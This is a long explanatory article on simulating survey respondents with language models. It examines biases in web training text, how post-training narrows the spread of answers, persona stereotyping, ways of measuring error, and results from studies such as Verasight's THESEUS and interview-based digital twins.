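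Pages that disappear from the web are not necessarily lost from training text. Pew drew its sample from the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that saves copies of web pages and shares them freely, so a model could have learned from the saved copy of a page that later disappeared. A page that disappeared before any crawler found it could not have entered the sample, so the 38% is subject to survivorship bias. Even if a model did learn a claim from a page that has since disappeared, a reader may be unable to find the page and check where the claim came from.

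### Crawlers, languages and copyright

Common Crawl notes that many training sets are filtered versions of its archive, including Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. It has also acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

The size of that bias is hard to determine because estimates of English's share of the web differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. OBDILCI's *WWW state of multilingualism* counts pages instead of sites and estimates English at 20% and Chinese at 19%. The choice of unit accounts for some of the difference, since a site with a million pages counts once in W3Techs' figures. The estimates also depend on the popularity of the sites counted. Among the million most visited sites, OBDILCI's estimate drops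 from 19% to 2.8% for Chinese and from 3.8% to 0.75% for Hindi. A collection that favours popular sites would therefore lose most of its Chinese and Hindi pages.

Smaller languages hardly appear in Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl. The 1.7 billion is a rough figure, because Keenable found speaker numbers for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl began asking speakers of other languages to help improve its coverage in December 2024. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports that it is still working on identifying languages and supporting those that large web datasets often overlook.

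Site owners can ask crawlers to skip pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt. According to its statistics page, Common Crawl respects these requests and limits the load it puts on any one server, and highly ranked domains tend to be under-represented in its crawls. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, its interviews and poll reports drop out of the crawl, but other people's comments on them may remain. A developer can license some of the blocked text, but is more likely to negotiate with a large publisher than with the owner of a village blog.

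Copyright also removes text according to its date. Silcock and Dell used only newspapers that were out of copyright. Their collection has 3.7 million headlines from the 1970s but only 0.7 million from the 1980s, because a change in US copyright law took effect in January 1978. Few American papers outside the most widely circulated ones had copyrighted their news, so the collection consists of local papers. OpenWebText has the opposite skew, toward large international news outlets.

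Some developers have used copyrighted text regardless. The Pile, a widely used training set, included Books3, a collection that apparently came from a file of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the most common authors in Books3 were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

### What quality filters keep

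Raw web text contains a lot of spam, computer code and repeated legal notices, and developers use automatic filters to remove it. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish a set of reference texts from random web pages. The classifier scored each new page by how closely it resembled the reference texts, and OpenAI used the scores to decide which pages to keep.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description, with Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference texts. They then applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School papers were a clever choice because the genre stays much the same from place to place while the wealth of the area varies. After dropping schools with incomplete data, they compared the average scores of 968 schools, where a score is the filter's estimated probability that an article is of high quality:

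| Difference between schools, other things equal | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | 6.9 points lower |
| 17 points more adults with a degree | 1 point higher |
| Home values twice as high | 1 point higher |
| Four times as many students | about 1 point higher |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The estimates imply a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county and one in an entirely rural county where the share of adults with degrees is 40 points lower and homes cost a quarter as much. But all the measured traits together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so the filter's output depended mostly on other things.

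One of those was subject matter. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Another was style. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants to learn what people think, because people often state their opinions in the first person.

The filter's scores also did not indicate accuracy, so a false story written in the style of a news agency could easily pass. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores.

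Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters, several of which are meant to keep only English pages, on their 10.3 million websites. When they set each filter to discard roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, a filter trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text removed about 20% of the pages from sites whose owners called themselves "momma" or "mama". Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower. One language filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as pages associated with Northern Europe, although all of them had already passed another test for English. Some of these pages were product lists, but the language filters still gave Asian pages lower scores after Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic. The filters made errors on pages that contained unfamiliar names or mixed English with another language. Common Crawl also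 uses CLD2 to identify languages, so its language statistics probably contain some of the same errors.

Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's GDP and its scores. They tested the filters one at a time, whereas developers combine several, and the companies behind the best-known models often don't document what they use.

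### Why more text does not help, and when reweighting does

The formula for selection bias doesn't include the size of the collection. If the imaginary country's collection grows tenfold and both groups' text grows in proportion, support in the text is still 57%, just as extra synthetic respondents leave a simulation's bias unchanged. More text helps if it comes from the people who were missing. Beelen and colleagues found that later phases of digitisation focused more on neutral and independent newspapers, and the collection improved because of that change in what people chose to scan.

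If the second group left some text, reweighting can help as it does in a poll. The first group supplies 89% of the pages but is half the population, so an analyst counts each of its pages as 0.56 of a page and each page from the second group as 4.5. This brings the estimate back to 45%. But the uneven weights create a large design effect, so 1,000 weighted pages carry only as much information as about 395 unweighted ones, even if every page has a different author.

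The correction works only if the analyst knows which group wrote each page and how large each group is, and can assume that a group's writers think like its other members. That assumption is often wrong. If 50% of the second group's writers support the policy, compared with 30% of the whole group, the reweighted figure is 55% instead of 45%. Mitchell's directories supply labels and totals for Victorian newspapers, at least for titles. The web has no comparable source. Even among sites with an "about" page, Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to only 63%, and they didn't try to identify race or gender, which people rarely state there.

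Analysts also have to decide what the text should represent. Beelen and colleagues note that a collection with no Radical newspapers could look almost unbiased compared with the Victorian press as a whole, because there were so few Radical titles. It would still leave out an important part of political argument. They therefore also compare the collection with a standard that gives minority views more weight than their share of titles. But they warn that some perspectives are missing from the archive entirely, and weighting cannot recover those.

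If the second group in the example had left no text, the remaining text would show 60% support. True support could then be anywhere from 30%, if nobody in the second group agrees, to 80%, if everyone does. Narrowing that range requires evidence from outside the text or an assumption about that group.

Silicon sampling, in effect, tries to reweight the answers. The operator gives the model personas in the same proportions as the census so that each group gets its proper share, which could correct for some groups writing far more than others. However, most web pages don't state their author's age, income or race, so the model has to infer what a group thinks partly from what others write about it. Published polls fill some of the gaps, because pollsters interview people who would never write an article, but polls cover only the questions that somebody has already asked.

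### Machine-written text

Some of the words in newer training text have no human author. Wikipedia is an unusually clear example because it keeps track of its bots. One of them, Lsjbot, built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, creates articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. Seets and colleagues report that by January 2025 the Cebuano edition had 6.1 million articles, second only to English and twice as many as German, although it has few active users. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of how much Cebuano speakers write. Bots also made nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits in 2024, but much of that work is fixing links, updating statistics and undoing vandalism, so it doesn't mean that bots wrote 40% of the text.

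Elsewhere on the web, pages written by language models usually carry no reliable label, and a crawler saves them along with everything else. Quality filters may not remove them. A filter that selects pages resembling news and encyclopedia articles is poorly suited to catching text from models that can imitate both. Training text from before chatbots became popular in late 2022 largely avoids the problem, but it lacks everything people have written since.

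Human contributions could shrink at the same time. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, and blamed generative AI and AI search summaries. If fewer people visit Wikipedia, fewer may edit it, though the page views don't show that this has happened.

The effect of machine-written text on the balance of opinion depends on how faithfully models reproduce the mix of views in their training text. Suppose that a fifth of the imaginary country's next collection comes from models trained on the old one. If 57% of their text supports the policy, the overall figure stays at 57%, and the collection is a quarter larger but contains no new opinions. If the models always produce the majority view instead, support in the collection rises to 65%, while support among the people is still 45%.

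## How training narrows the range of answers

Even if the training text represents a country perfectly, with 60% of its writers supporting a policy and 40% opposing it, a model trained on that text might answer "support" every time. The second premise, that the model preserves the spread of views, can therefore fail when the first holds.

### From a 60/40 split to a single answer

Learning to predict text does not by itself push a model to drop the minority view. For each token, the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next word is "support" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40% of the time, a model that assigns exactly those probabilities averages a penalty of 0.67. A model that puts 99% on "support" and 1% on "oppose" averages 1.85, because the penalty is 4.6 each time the next word is "oppose".

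The incentive is different if an answer simply counts as right or wrong. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, work out the best strategy for that case. If a share $p$ of people support the policy and the model answers "support" with probability $q$, its chance of matching a randomly chosen person is

$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.6$ this comes to $0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when the model always answers "support". It then matches 60% of people, whereas a model that answered in the true proportions would match only 52%. Li and colleagues call this the accuracy-optimisation hypothesis and propose that it explains why simulated groups are so uniform. They attribute it to next-token prediction. However, the logarithmic penalty used in that training rewards true proportions, so the hypothesis fits better with later training that rewards a model for giving one good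 answer.

Lowering the temperature also widens the split, from 60/40 to about 69/31 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 100/0 near zero. An operator can avoid this by leaving the temperature at 1, but that helps only if the model still gives the minority view a reasonable probability.

### What post-training changes

After post-training, a language model often repeats the same answer when asked a question many times. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. They also tested 100 combinations of a persona and a Pew survey question, asking the model each one 50 times at a temperature of 1. For 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same.

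Raising the temperature can't fix this. In some of the tests with stated proportions, the top option scored more than 14 units above the runner-up. With a gap of 14, the runner-up comes up about once in 1.2 million draws at a temperature of 1, and about once in 1,100 at a temperature of 2, the highest setting available. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

To find out where the narrowing comes from, Jang and colleagues compared open models before and after post-training on five tasks with known proportions. They measured the mismatch as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to give the right percentages. Post-training raised the average mismatch from 19% to 34% for a Llama model, from 20% to 45% for a Mistral model and from 20% to 54% for a Qwen model. For OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage, the mismatch grew each time:

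| Stage of OLMo-2's training | Average mismatch |
|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 24% |
| Training on example answers | 32% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 44% |

Extra training alone does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. A Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens of ordinary prediction, mostly for coding, did no worse than its base model. Narrowing also doesn't require raters with strong opinions. Mistral's developers describe post-training on example answers alone, without human ratings, and their model narrowed too. Ratings may still contribute. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) partly attributes the narrowing to "typicality bias", the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text.

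Post-training can also change which opinion a model is most likely to give. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, using the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. The answers of the base models (those without post-training) were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and affluent people, which roughly matched what OpenAI had reported about the workers who rated its models' answers. AI21's post-trained model did not show the same shift.

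OpenAI's post-trained model text-davinci-003 answered less like both conservatives and liberals than the base model davinci did, which suggests that the change was not simply a move to the left. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, davinci scored 0.773 for conservatives and 0.774 for liberals. The post-trained model scored 0.683 and 0.721, a smaller drop for liberals. Similarity fell mainly because the answers became less varied. The post-trained model typically put more than 99% of the probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Telling the models to answer as members of a group made their answers only modestly more like that group's, and they still matched some groups better than others.

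Those models are long obsolete, but some newer ones also lean toward approved positions. In the European comparison by Suchecki and Florès, the respondents simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini were more worried about climate change, more supportive of redistribution and less keen on obedience in children than the real respondents were. The average answer was off by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) found that three models, on average, gave socially desirable answers more often than respondents to a 2020 American election survey did. But no single correction for "liberal bias" would work, because on whether most people can be trusted, Gemini's simulated respondents were too suspicious and GPT-5-mini's too trusting. Suchecki and Florès tested no base models, so their results don't show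 that post-training caused the lean.

### Option order, wording and "don't know"

Some of what looks like opinion in these tests may be a tendency to pick certain letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and shuffled the answer options. All the models leaned toward whichever option was labeled A. Once the researchers averaged over the different orders, the base models' answers were split almost evenly among the options, whatever the question. People divide about equally when asked their sex, and nearly all say no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the models' answers were about equally spread on both questions. Even GPT-4, which came closest to the census, was nearer to the real figures than to an even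 split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This gives a rival explanation for the results of Santurkar and colleagues. A model that splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew surveys, those groups included moderates and people on low incomes, whom the base models had seemed to represent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the liberal shift after post-training could be an artefact too. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their results held, so the two teams disagree.

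A close match between a model's answers and a population's can be misleading. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their answers matched the percentages that an OLMo model gave. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Both the Mongolians' answers and the model's were spread almost evenly over the options.

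If a model always picks the option labelled A, and the researcher shuffles which of two answers gets that label, the model will appear to favour each answer half the time. All the variety comes from the shuffling, so an even split is consistent with the finding that models repeat themselves.

The order of options affects people too, but models also react to changes that people would barely notice. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that reversing the options had no significant effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but scrambling letters inside words did. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) flipped the answer scale for half of its samples from a small model, and the average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale, toward the options at the end of the list. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that researchers disagree about the direction of the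 bias but not its size. It recommends shuffling the options, since neither warning the model about the bias nor having it reason first removes it. Suchecki and Florès always listed the options in the same order, so order effects may account for some of the lean they found.

Models also rarely decline to answer. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% on questions with a "refused" option, even though developers encourage post-trained models not to take sides on contentious issues. Researchers commonly set refusals aside and rescale the other answers to 100%. Suppose that 48% of people support a policy, 32% oppose it and 20% don't know. Rescaling gives 60% support and 40% opposition, which leaves out the fifth of the public who don't know.

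Lack of interest can also nearly disappear from synthetic answers. In the European survey, 20.1% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, compared with 0.1% of the synthetic respondents. Around 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", an answer that only a third of the real people gave. A campaign that tested its leaflets on these synthetic respondents might overestimate how much attention real voters would pay to them.

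### How a persona invites the typical answer

Personas, which are meant to restore variety to the answers, can make the narrowing harder to see. Suppose that support for a policy is 55% in one group and 45% in another of equal size. If the model gives each persona its group's most common answer, the first group will be unanimously in favour and the second unanimously against. Overall support will still be 50%, which is correct, but the gap between the groups will have grown from 10 points to 100.

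Li and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey. They built 395 personas from the combinations of sex, race, education and religion among its respondents, and asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used the models' probabilities directly, so the temperature made no difference. On abortion, more than 95% of the real respondents gave the same answer in 40% of the groups, while GPT-4 and the largest Llama model reached that level of agreement in 80% of the groups. On immigration, the share of groups was 30% for people and close to 100% for every model except the smallest. The true gap is probably larger, because the survey had only about 16 respondents per group and small groups make people look more uniform than they are. A group with one member, for example, is always unanimous.

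Their results also show why accuracy is a poor test of a simulated population. GPT-4's answers on abortion had a 49% chance of matching those of a real group member. Answers drawn in each group's true proportions would have matched 44% of the time, and always giving the group's most common answer would have matched 56% of the time. A researcher who scored simulations by matches would therefore rate GPT-4 above a simulation that reproduced the true distribution of opinion exactly.

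The paper's title refers to Heidegger's *das Man*, the anonymous "they" in phrases like "they say". Li and colleagues argue that a persona brings out what "they" say about a group, and that these stereotypes needn't be consistent with one another. When the persona gave no more than sex, race and education, GPT-4's dominant answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Adding religion changed the dominant answer to allowing abortion by law only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. In a real survey, the subgroups always add up to the total, but here the simulated majority depended on how many details the operator had put in the persona.

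Suchecki and Florès examined which persona details best predicted the models' answers. The models relied heavily on details that resembled the question. For GPT-5-mini, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in answers about reducing income differences. Among real people it accounted for 14%, and the best predictor was the country they lived in, which has no obvious verbal link to the question. When the researchers withheld the three most influential details for each question, the persona explained about half as much of the variation, and the model relied more on some of the remaining details.

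### Three faults that look alike

Critics often describe all these results as bias or flattening, but the faults are distinct and a simulation can have one without the others. Take an invented question on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Average, group A | Average, group B | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 5.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong average | 7.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Too little spread | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
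| Exaggerated group difference | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Models also get averages wrong outside politics. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to generate 554,940 synthetic respondents from the profiles of 9,249 people in a 2012 American arts survey, and asked which of 17 kinds of music each respondent liked. The models overstated how many kinds people liked and caricatured the differences in taste by gender and race.

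Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that two Claude and two Llama models exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the models' answers. Larger models were no better, and often worse. In half of the American comparisons, the models picked the wrong group as the one that held an attitude most strongly, which would matter to anyone using a simulation to choose an audience.

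The total spread of answers can look about right even when a model shows too little disagreement within groups and exaggerates the differences between them, because the two errors offset each other. Gemini's answers in the European study had 87% as much variance as people's, but the variance that the personas couldn't explain was less than a third as large as it was among people. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between personas alone produced more variation than the total among real respondents.

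### Getting some of the range back

One remedy is to use a base model, which has had no post-training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered in free text, as if in an interview, which ruled out option-order effects, and another model sorted the replies into Pew's categories. The mismatch with real answers was 25–27% for the base models and 37–46% for the post-trained ones. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

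That is a modest improvement, since dividing the answers evenly among the four options would have given a mismatch of 27%. The base models beat an even split more clearly on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Developers also don't release base versions of the leading models, so most operators can't use this remedy with them.

Post-trained models are more accurate when asked directly for the percentages than when asked to answer as one persona at a time. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a mismatch of 14% when asked directly. Jang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o for the whole distribution in a single request reduced its mismatch from 46% to 22%. This suggests that models retain much of their information about minority views after post-training, even though single answers don't reveal it.

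Stated percentages also have faults. Liu and colleagues scored how evenly answers to World Values Survey questions were spread, with 1 meaning a perfectly even split. People's answers scored 0.77, the models' token probabilities scored between 0.17 and 0.51, and their stated percentages scored between 0.83 and 0.87, which is slightly too even. The two methods disagreed about the most popular answer on 37% of questions, and neither was clearly better at identifying the answer people chose most often. Chen and colleagues found that stated percentages brought the overall spread much closer to the human one but did not eliminate stereotyping. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of group membership slightly more when it gave percentages than when it gave single answers.

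A list of percentages also can't show whether the people who favour higher taxes are the same ones who distrust banks. That requires a complete set of answers from each respondent. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested whether simulated sets cover the range found among real people, and no model reached the human level on either of two surveys. Changing the temperature, the amount of reasoning or the number of simulated people didn't close the gap. Correcting the totals for each question helped, but the results were still worse than those of a simple statistical model fitted to real answers.

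When separate answers are essential, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from one call to the next. This reduced GPT-4o's mismatch from 46% to 36%, and the simulated gaps between Democrats and Republicans followed the real ones more closely. The method gets variety from the models' sensitivity to trivial changes, but nobody has explained why that variety should resemble real disagreement.

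Further training on survey results works better. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), training on the full distribution of people's answers reduced the average error of a Llama 2 base model from 0.173 to 0.106 and that of its chat version from 0.308 to 0.109, nearly closing the gap between them. Training the base model only on the most popular answer to each question gave the worst results of the approaches tested, which is consistent with the idea that rewarding the most common answer causes the narrowing. Training on the full distribution requires a large set of survey answers collected from people.

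## How closely simulated respondents match real surveys

Researchers test the third premise, that a persona picks out the views of the group it describes, by comparing simulated answers with the answers of the real people the personas are based on. The results range from almost perfect agreement to errors of 30 points, partly because researchers asked about different things and measured agreement in different ways.

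### Algorithmic fidelity

The best-known early success is *Out of One, Many* by Argyle and colleagues (2023). They introduced the term algorithmic fidelity for the degree to which a model's persona-conditioned answers reproduce the attitude patterns of the matching human groups. They proposed four criteria:

1. Readers can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer from an answer what sort of person the persona described.
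3. The answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
4. Ideas, demographic traits and behaviour are related to one another in the same way as in human data.

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, a 2020 model that had not been through the post-training that narrows newer models' answers. They took lists of words that Americans had used to describe Democrats and Republicans, and had GPT-3 write lists for personas with the same traits as those Americans. Human judges could hardly tell the two sets apart. They thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

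The next test used voters from the American National Election Studies. The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each voter and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person had voted.

| Election | Republican share, real voters | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% |

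GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the 2020 results. However, the backstories included each voter's party and ideology, and guessing that people vote for their own party would also get most votes right. Agreement on individual votes was highest in 2020, the year when the estimate of the overall vote share was furthest off.

For the fourth criterion, Argyle and colleagues compared how strongly pairs of answers went together in the two data sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was only 0.026. The result was strong but limited to American politics. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, adds that when they examined which parts of the backstory mattered, they did so only for vote predictions.

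A model could meet the second criterion by producing stereotypes. If every simulated Republican mentions guns and church, readers will identify the party more easily than they would from real Republicans' answers. The fourth criterion is much harder to meet this way, because exaggerated differences between groups would show up in the comparison with real answers. It is also the most relevant to anyone who wants to replace a survey.

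### Measuring the gap

Most later tests report the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between estimated and true percentages, ignoring direction. If a question has $K$ answer options, and a share $p_k$ of people and $\hat{p}_k$ of synthetic respondents choose option $k$, it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat{p}_k - p_k\right|$$

A small error for the whole population can hide large errors for the groups within it. Take a population with equal numbers of younger and older people:

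| | Real support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| 45 and over | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The topline is perfect, but the simulation is 12 points out for each group and wrong about which group is more favourable.

The number of answer options also affects the mean absolute error. Suppose a simulation puts approval of a president 3 points too high, disapproval 3 points too low and "don't know" exactly right. The mean absolute error is 2 points, because the correct third option brings down the average, but the gap between approval and disapproval is off by 6 points.

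Other researchers report correlations, which show whether the simulation puts things in the right order. If real support for three policies is 20%, 30% and 40%, and the simulated figures are 50%, 60% and 70%, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every figure is 30 points too high. That error may not matter to a company that only wants to know which policy is most popular.

Real samples have errors too, so it isn't fair to expect zero error from a simulation. If opinion splits evenly, a random sample of 1,000 people will miss the true share by 1.3 percentage points on average. A simulation with an error close to that is about as accurate as repeating the poll.

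### Good averages with the wrong relationships

In 2023, political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. They asked how warmly each persona felt toward groups such as liberals, Muslims and the two main parties, on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups ranked in roughly the same order as in the human data, and every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human average, which is a lenient standard because people's answers vary widely.

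The model did worse at reproducing how people's traits relate to their feelings, such as whether older people feel warmer toward immigrants than younger people who are otherwise alike. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) reports that 48% of the relationships estimated from the simulated answers differed significantly from those in the human data. The direction was reversed in nearly a third of those cases, or about 15% of all the relationships. Social scientists often run surveys to study these relationships, so reasonably accurate averages would be of little help to them.

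The simulated answers also varied too little, for the reasons in the previous section, which would have misled anyone using them to plan a real survey. Suppose a researcher wants to test whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. The simulated data implied that surveying 33 partisans would give a 99% chance of detecting the change, while the human data implied that it would take about 300. The real change was smaller and real people varied more, so a survey of 33 would probably have missed it.

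ChatGPT 3.5 is obsolete, and newer models may reproduce these relationships better. The same prompt also produced noticeably less extreme answers in July 2023 than in April 2023, because OpenAI had updated the model in between. This could happen with any model that a company can change at will.

### Verasight's attempt to build a better simulation

Verasight, a company that surveys real people for clients, published a series of tests of simulated respondents in 2025 and the first half of 2026. It has an interest in the outcome because it could lose business if clients switched to simulations. But it published prompts and error figures that let readers check much of its reasoning, and in its last test it made a serious effort to get simulation to work.

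For the first test, Verasight polled 1,500 American adults and gave several models a persona for each of them. According to the results quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real percentages by 4 to 23 points on Trump's approval and the "generic ballot", a standard question about which party's candidate a person would vote for in a congressional election.

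Morris and colleagues note in their later review of the series that even the version that came within about 4 points on Trump's approval misclassified about 20% of the people who actually disapproved of him as approving. On a less familiar question, about limiting local zoning rules so that builders can put up more homes, the same version wrongly showed the less popular side ahead.

By June 2026, Morris and colleagues had built a much more elaborate system called THESEUS. They took 1,000 anonymous records of adult citizens from a Census Bureau survey, so that each simulated person began with a real combination of age, race, income and place. Then they used about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They gave GPT-5.4 each profile, and it estimated how likely that person was to give each possible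 answer to each of 16 questions. They then weighted the results as pollsters weight a real poll.

The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions:

| Question | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Generic ballot | 1.8 points |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 points |
| Tariffs | 5.3 points |
| Single-payer healthcare | 6.5 points |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 9.2 points |
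| Trade-offs in the federal budget | 11.0 points |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 points |

The first two errors are close to those expected from another real poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues call this "genuinely impressive", and it is a large improvement on their first attempts. But party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in answers to those two questions, and the profiles already contained all three. Much of the toplines' accuracy therefore came from human interviews, which had supplied the correct balance of Democrats and Republicans.

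Human assumptions may also have helped the simulation match how often people answer "don't know". The models in the first test almost never gave this answer. The THESEUS prompt gave GPT-5.4 a target of 2–5% "don't know" answers for familiar questions and 18–35% for obscure ones. A realistic share of undecided people in the simulation would therefore come partly from the researchers' estimate.

The errors were larger for political groups, averaging 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, because the simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough and the simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough. ChatGPT 3.5, by contrast, had exaggerated partisanship.

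The way the team built the profiles may explain the difference. They predicted party, ideology and vote with separate statistical models, each using only demographic and geographic information. This could easily produce too many Republicans who held liberal views or voted for Kamala Harris, and their answers would pull the Republican average toward the middle. Race came directly from the census records, and the answers of simulated Black voters were appropriately one-sided. Morris and colleagues don't test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the error came from how they built the respondents and not from GPT-5.4.

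The predicted attitudes account for an estimated 3.6 of the 6.6 points of error, and the language model for the other 3.0. This split is only a rough guide, because errors from two sources can cancel or reinforce each other and may not simply add up.

Having the model reason through each person's profile before answering reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Adding current news to the prompts increased the error on most questions, because the model treated the national picture in the news as a guide to how each person should answer, which made the simulated people too similar.

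### Twins of particular people

Verasight calls its synthetic respondents digital twins, but each one combines a census record with predicted attitudes and does not correspond to a real person. A digital twin in the stricter sense is built from detailed data about one real person. This gives the method its best chance of success, because the model doesn't have to predict everything from a few demographic traits.

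The most encouraging result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views. The researchers then gave a model each person's transcript and had it answer the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey, as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

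The twins' answers matched the participants' first answers about 69% of the time. The participants gave the same answer both times 81% of the time, so the twins were about 85% as accurate as the participants' own later answers. This adjustment is sensible because a simulation can't reasonably be expected to predict answers that people change within two weeks. But the widely repeated 85% is a ratio, and the twins were wrong on almost a third of the answers.

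Twins built from interviews did considerably better than those built only from demographic traits, which reached about 71% on the same adjusted measure. Wang notes that using interviews or previous survey answers also reduced the differences in accuracy between racial and ideological groups. This is good evidence that the right details about a person can make simulated answers more accurate.

A public data set called Twin-2K-500 lets researchers repeat the exercise with over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that twins built from these data matched people's answers to other questions 72% of the time, or 88% after the adjustment for people's own inconsistency. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested. An experimental effect might be how much more people are willing to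 pay for a product after reading a favourable review.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, by a team that includes Olivier Toubia, then tested such twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between a twin's answers and those of its human original was about 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation between people. They were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers when it had no information about the individual.

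Both this figure and the 88% can be right. If 85% of people say yes to a question and every twin says yes, the twins are right 85% of the time but provide no information about who says no. Accuracy can be high because most people agree on the questions, whereas correlation depends on getting the differences between people right. The choice of questions probably matters too, because the earlier tests used well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training text.

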